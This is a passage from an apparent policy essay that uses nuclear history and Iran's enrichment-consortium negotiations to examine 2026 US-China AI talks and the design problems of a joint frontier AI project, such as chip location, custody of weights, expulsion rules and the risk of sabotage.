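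Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works commonly acknowledge that AI is a general-purpose technology, changes quickly, depends heavily on private companies and is harder to monitor, and that governments do not agree about its danger as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison remains useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and warnings from past mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

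Her point about past mistakes applies well to Iran, since a failed negotiation can reveal problems even if its terms would not suit AI. But the review only shows how scholars use the analogy, so it is not evidence that policies based on it succeed. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, nuclear history is also a single case, and nobody can rerun it with different choices.

### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

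The first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, made little progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie's May 2026 analysis opposed trading chips for Chinese safety commitments and called a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable".

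Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that month to resume government talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In late September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

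In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI.

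That understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Disputes over chips and export controls remained open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

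Xi has called for wider cooperation on AI but has not proposed a joint project with the United States. He said in July that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Publishing models would be hard to combine with a joint project that had to keep its weights secret.

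Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to use his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a broader AI "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese approval, according to a Politico report relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

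None of these talks has produced an agreement to share ownership of frontier AI or limit its development. The incident channel could be useful well before such an agreement exists. If a government mistook an accident at a data centre for sabotage, or a large training run for a bid for dominance, a direct explanation might prevent retaliation, though each side would still decide what to report.

### Design questions from the Iranian record

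In 2025 the United States and Iran both endorsed the word "consortium" without agreeing on where the enrichment plant would be. The designers of a joint AI project could also postpone the argument over where to put the chips, but they would probably have it later, after the partners had made promises at home. They would need to decide on a location and calculate what each host country could do alone with the chips on its territory.

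The partners would need separate rules for custody of the model's weights, because states other than the one hosting the chips may also be able to copy them. They would have to agree on who could see the complete weights, who could change them and whose consent a new training run required. Under a black-box enrichment arrangement, Iran's partners would have known which side had the centrifuge designs, but partners in an AI project might have to assume that every member's intelligence service would eventually get a copy of the weights. They would then have to rely on limits on chips outside the project.

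Rules for expulsion should cover both a host that removes its partners and partners that cut off a member. Iran kept its Eurodif shares after it lost its claim to the uranium, so shares alone would not reassure a state that had closed its national AI project. The state might keep enough chips to restart that project, but those chips would shorten its breakout time if it stole the weights. There may be no number of chips that reassures both the state and its partners.

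A project shared by the United States and China would leave out other nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A joint project could deepen such a country's fears by ending the competition between its two strongest rivals. Excluded states would be in a similar position to Israel, which could judge Iran's consortium only from outside. They would need some way to check the AI project's claims without receiving a list of targets.

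The partners would also need protection before they signed an agreement. Both wars with Iran began when more talks were scheduled. Negotiators for an AI project would have to disclose data centres and chip stocks early enough for the other side to judge the offer, and that information could be used for sabotage if the talks failed. The two sides could exchange the information in stages and promise not to interfere with each other's projects in the meantime. But sabotage can look like an accident, so one government might break that promise and the other might be unable to prove it.
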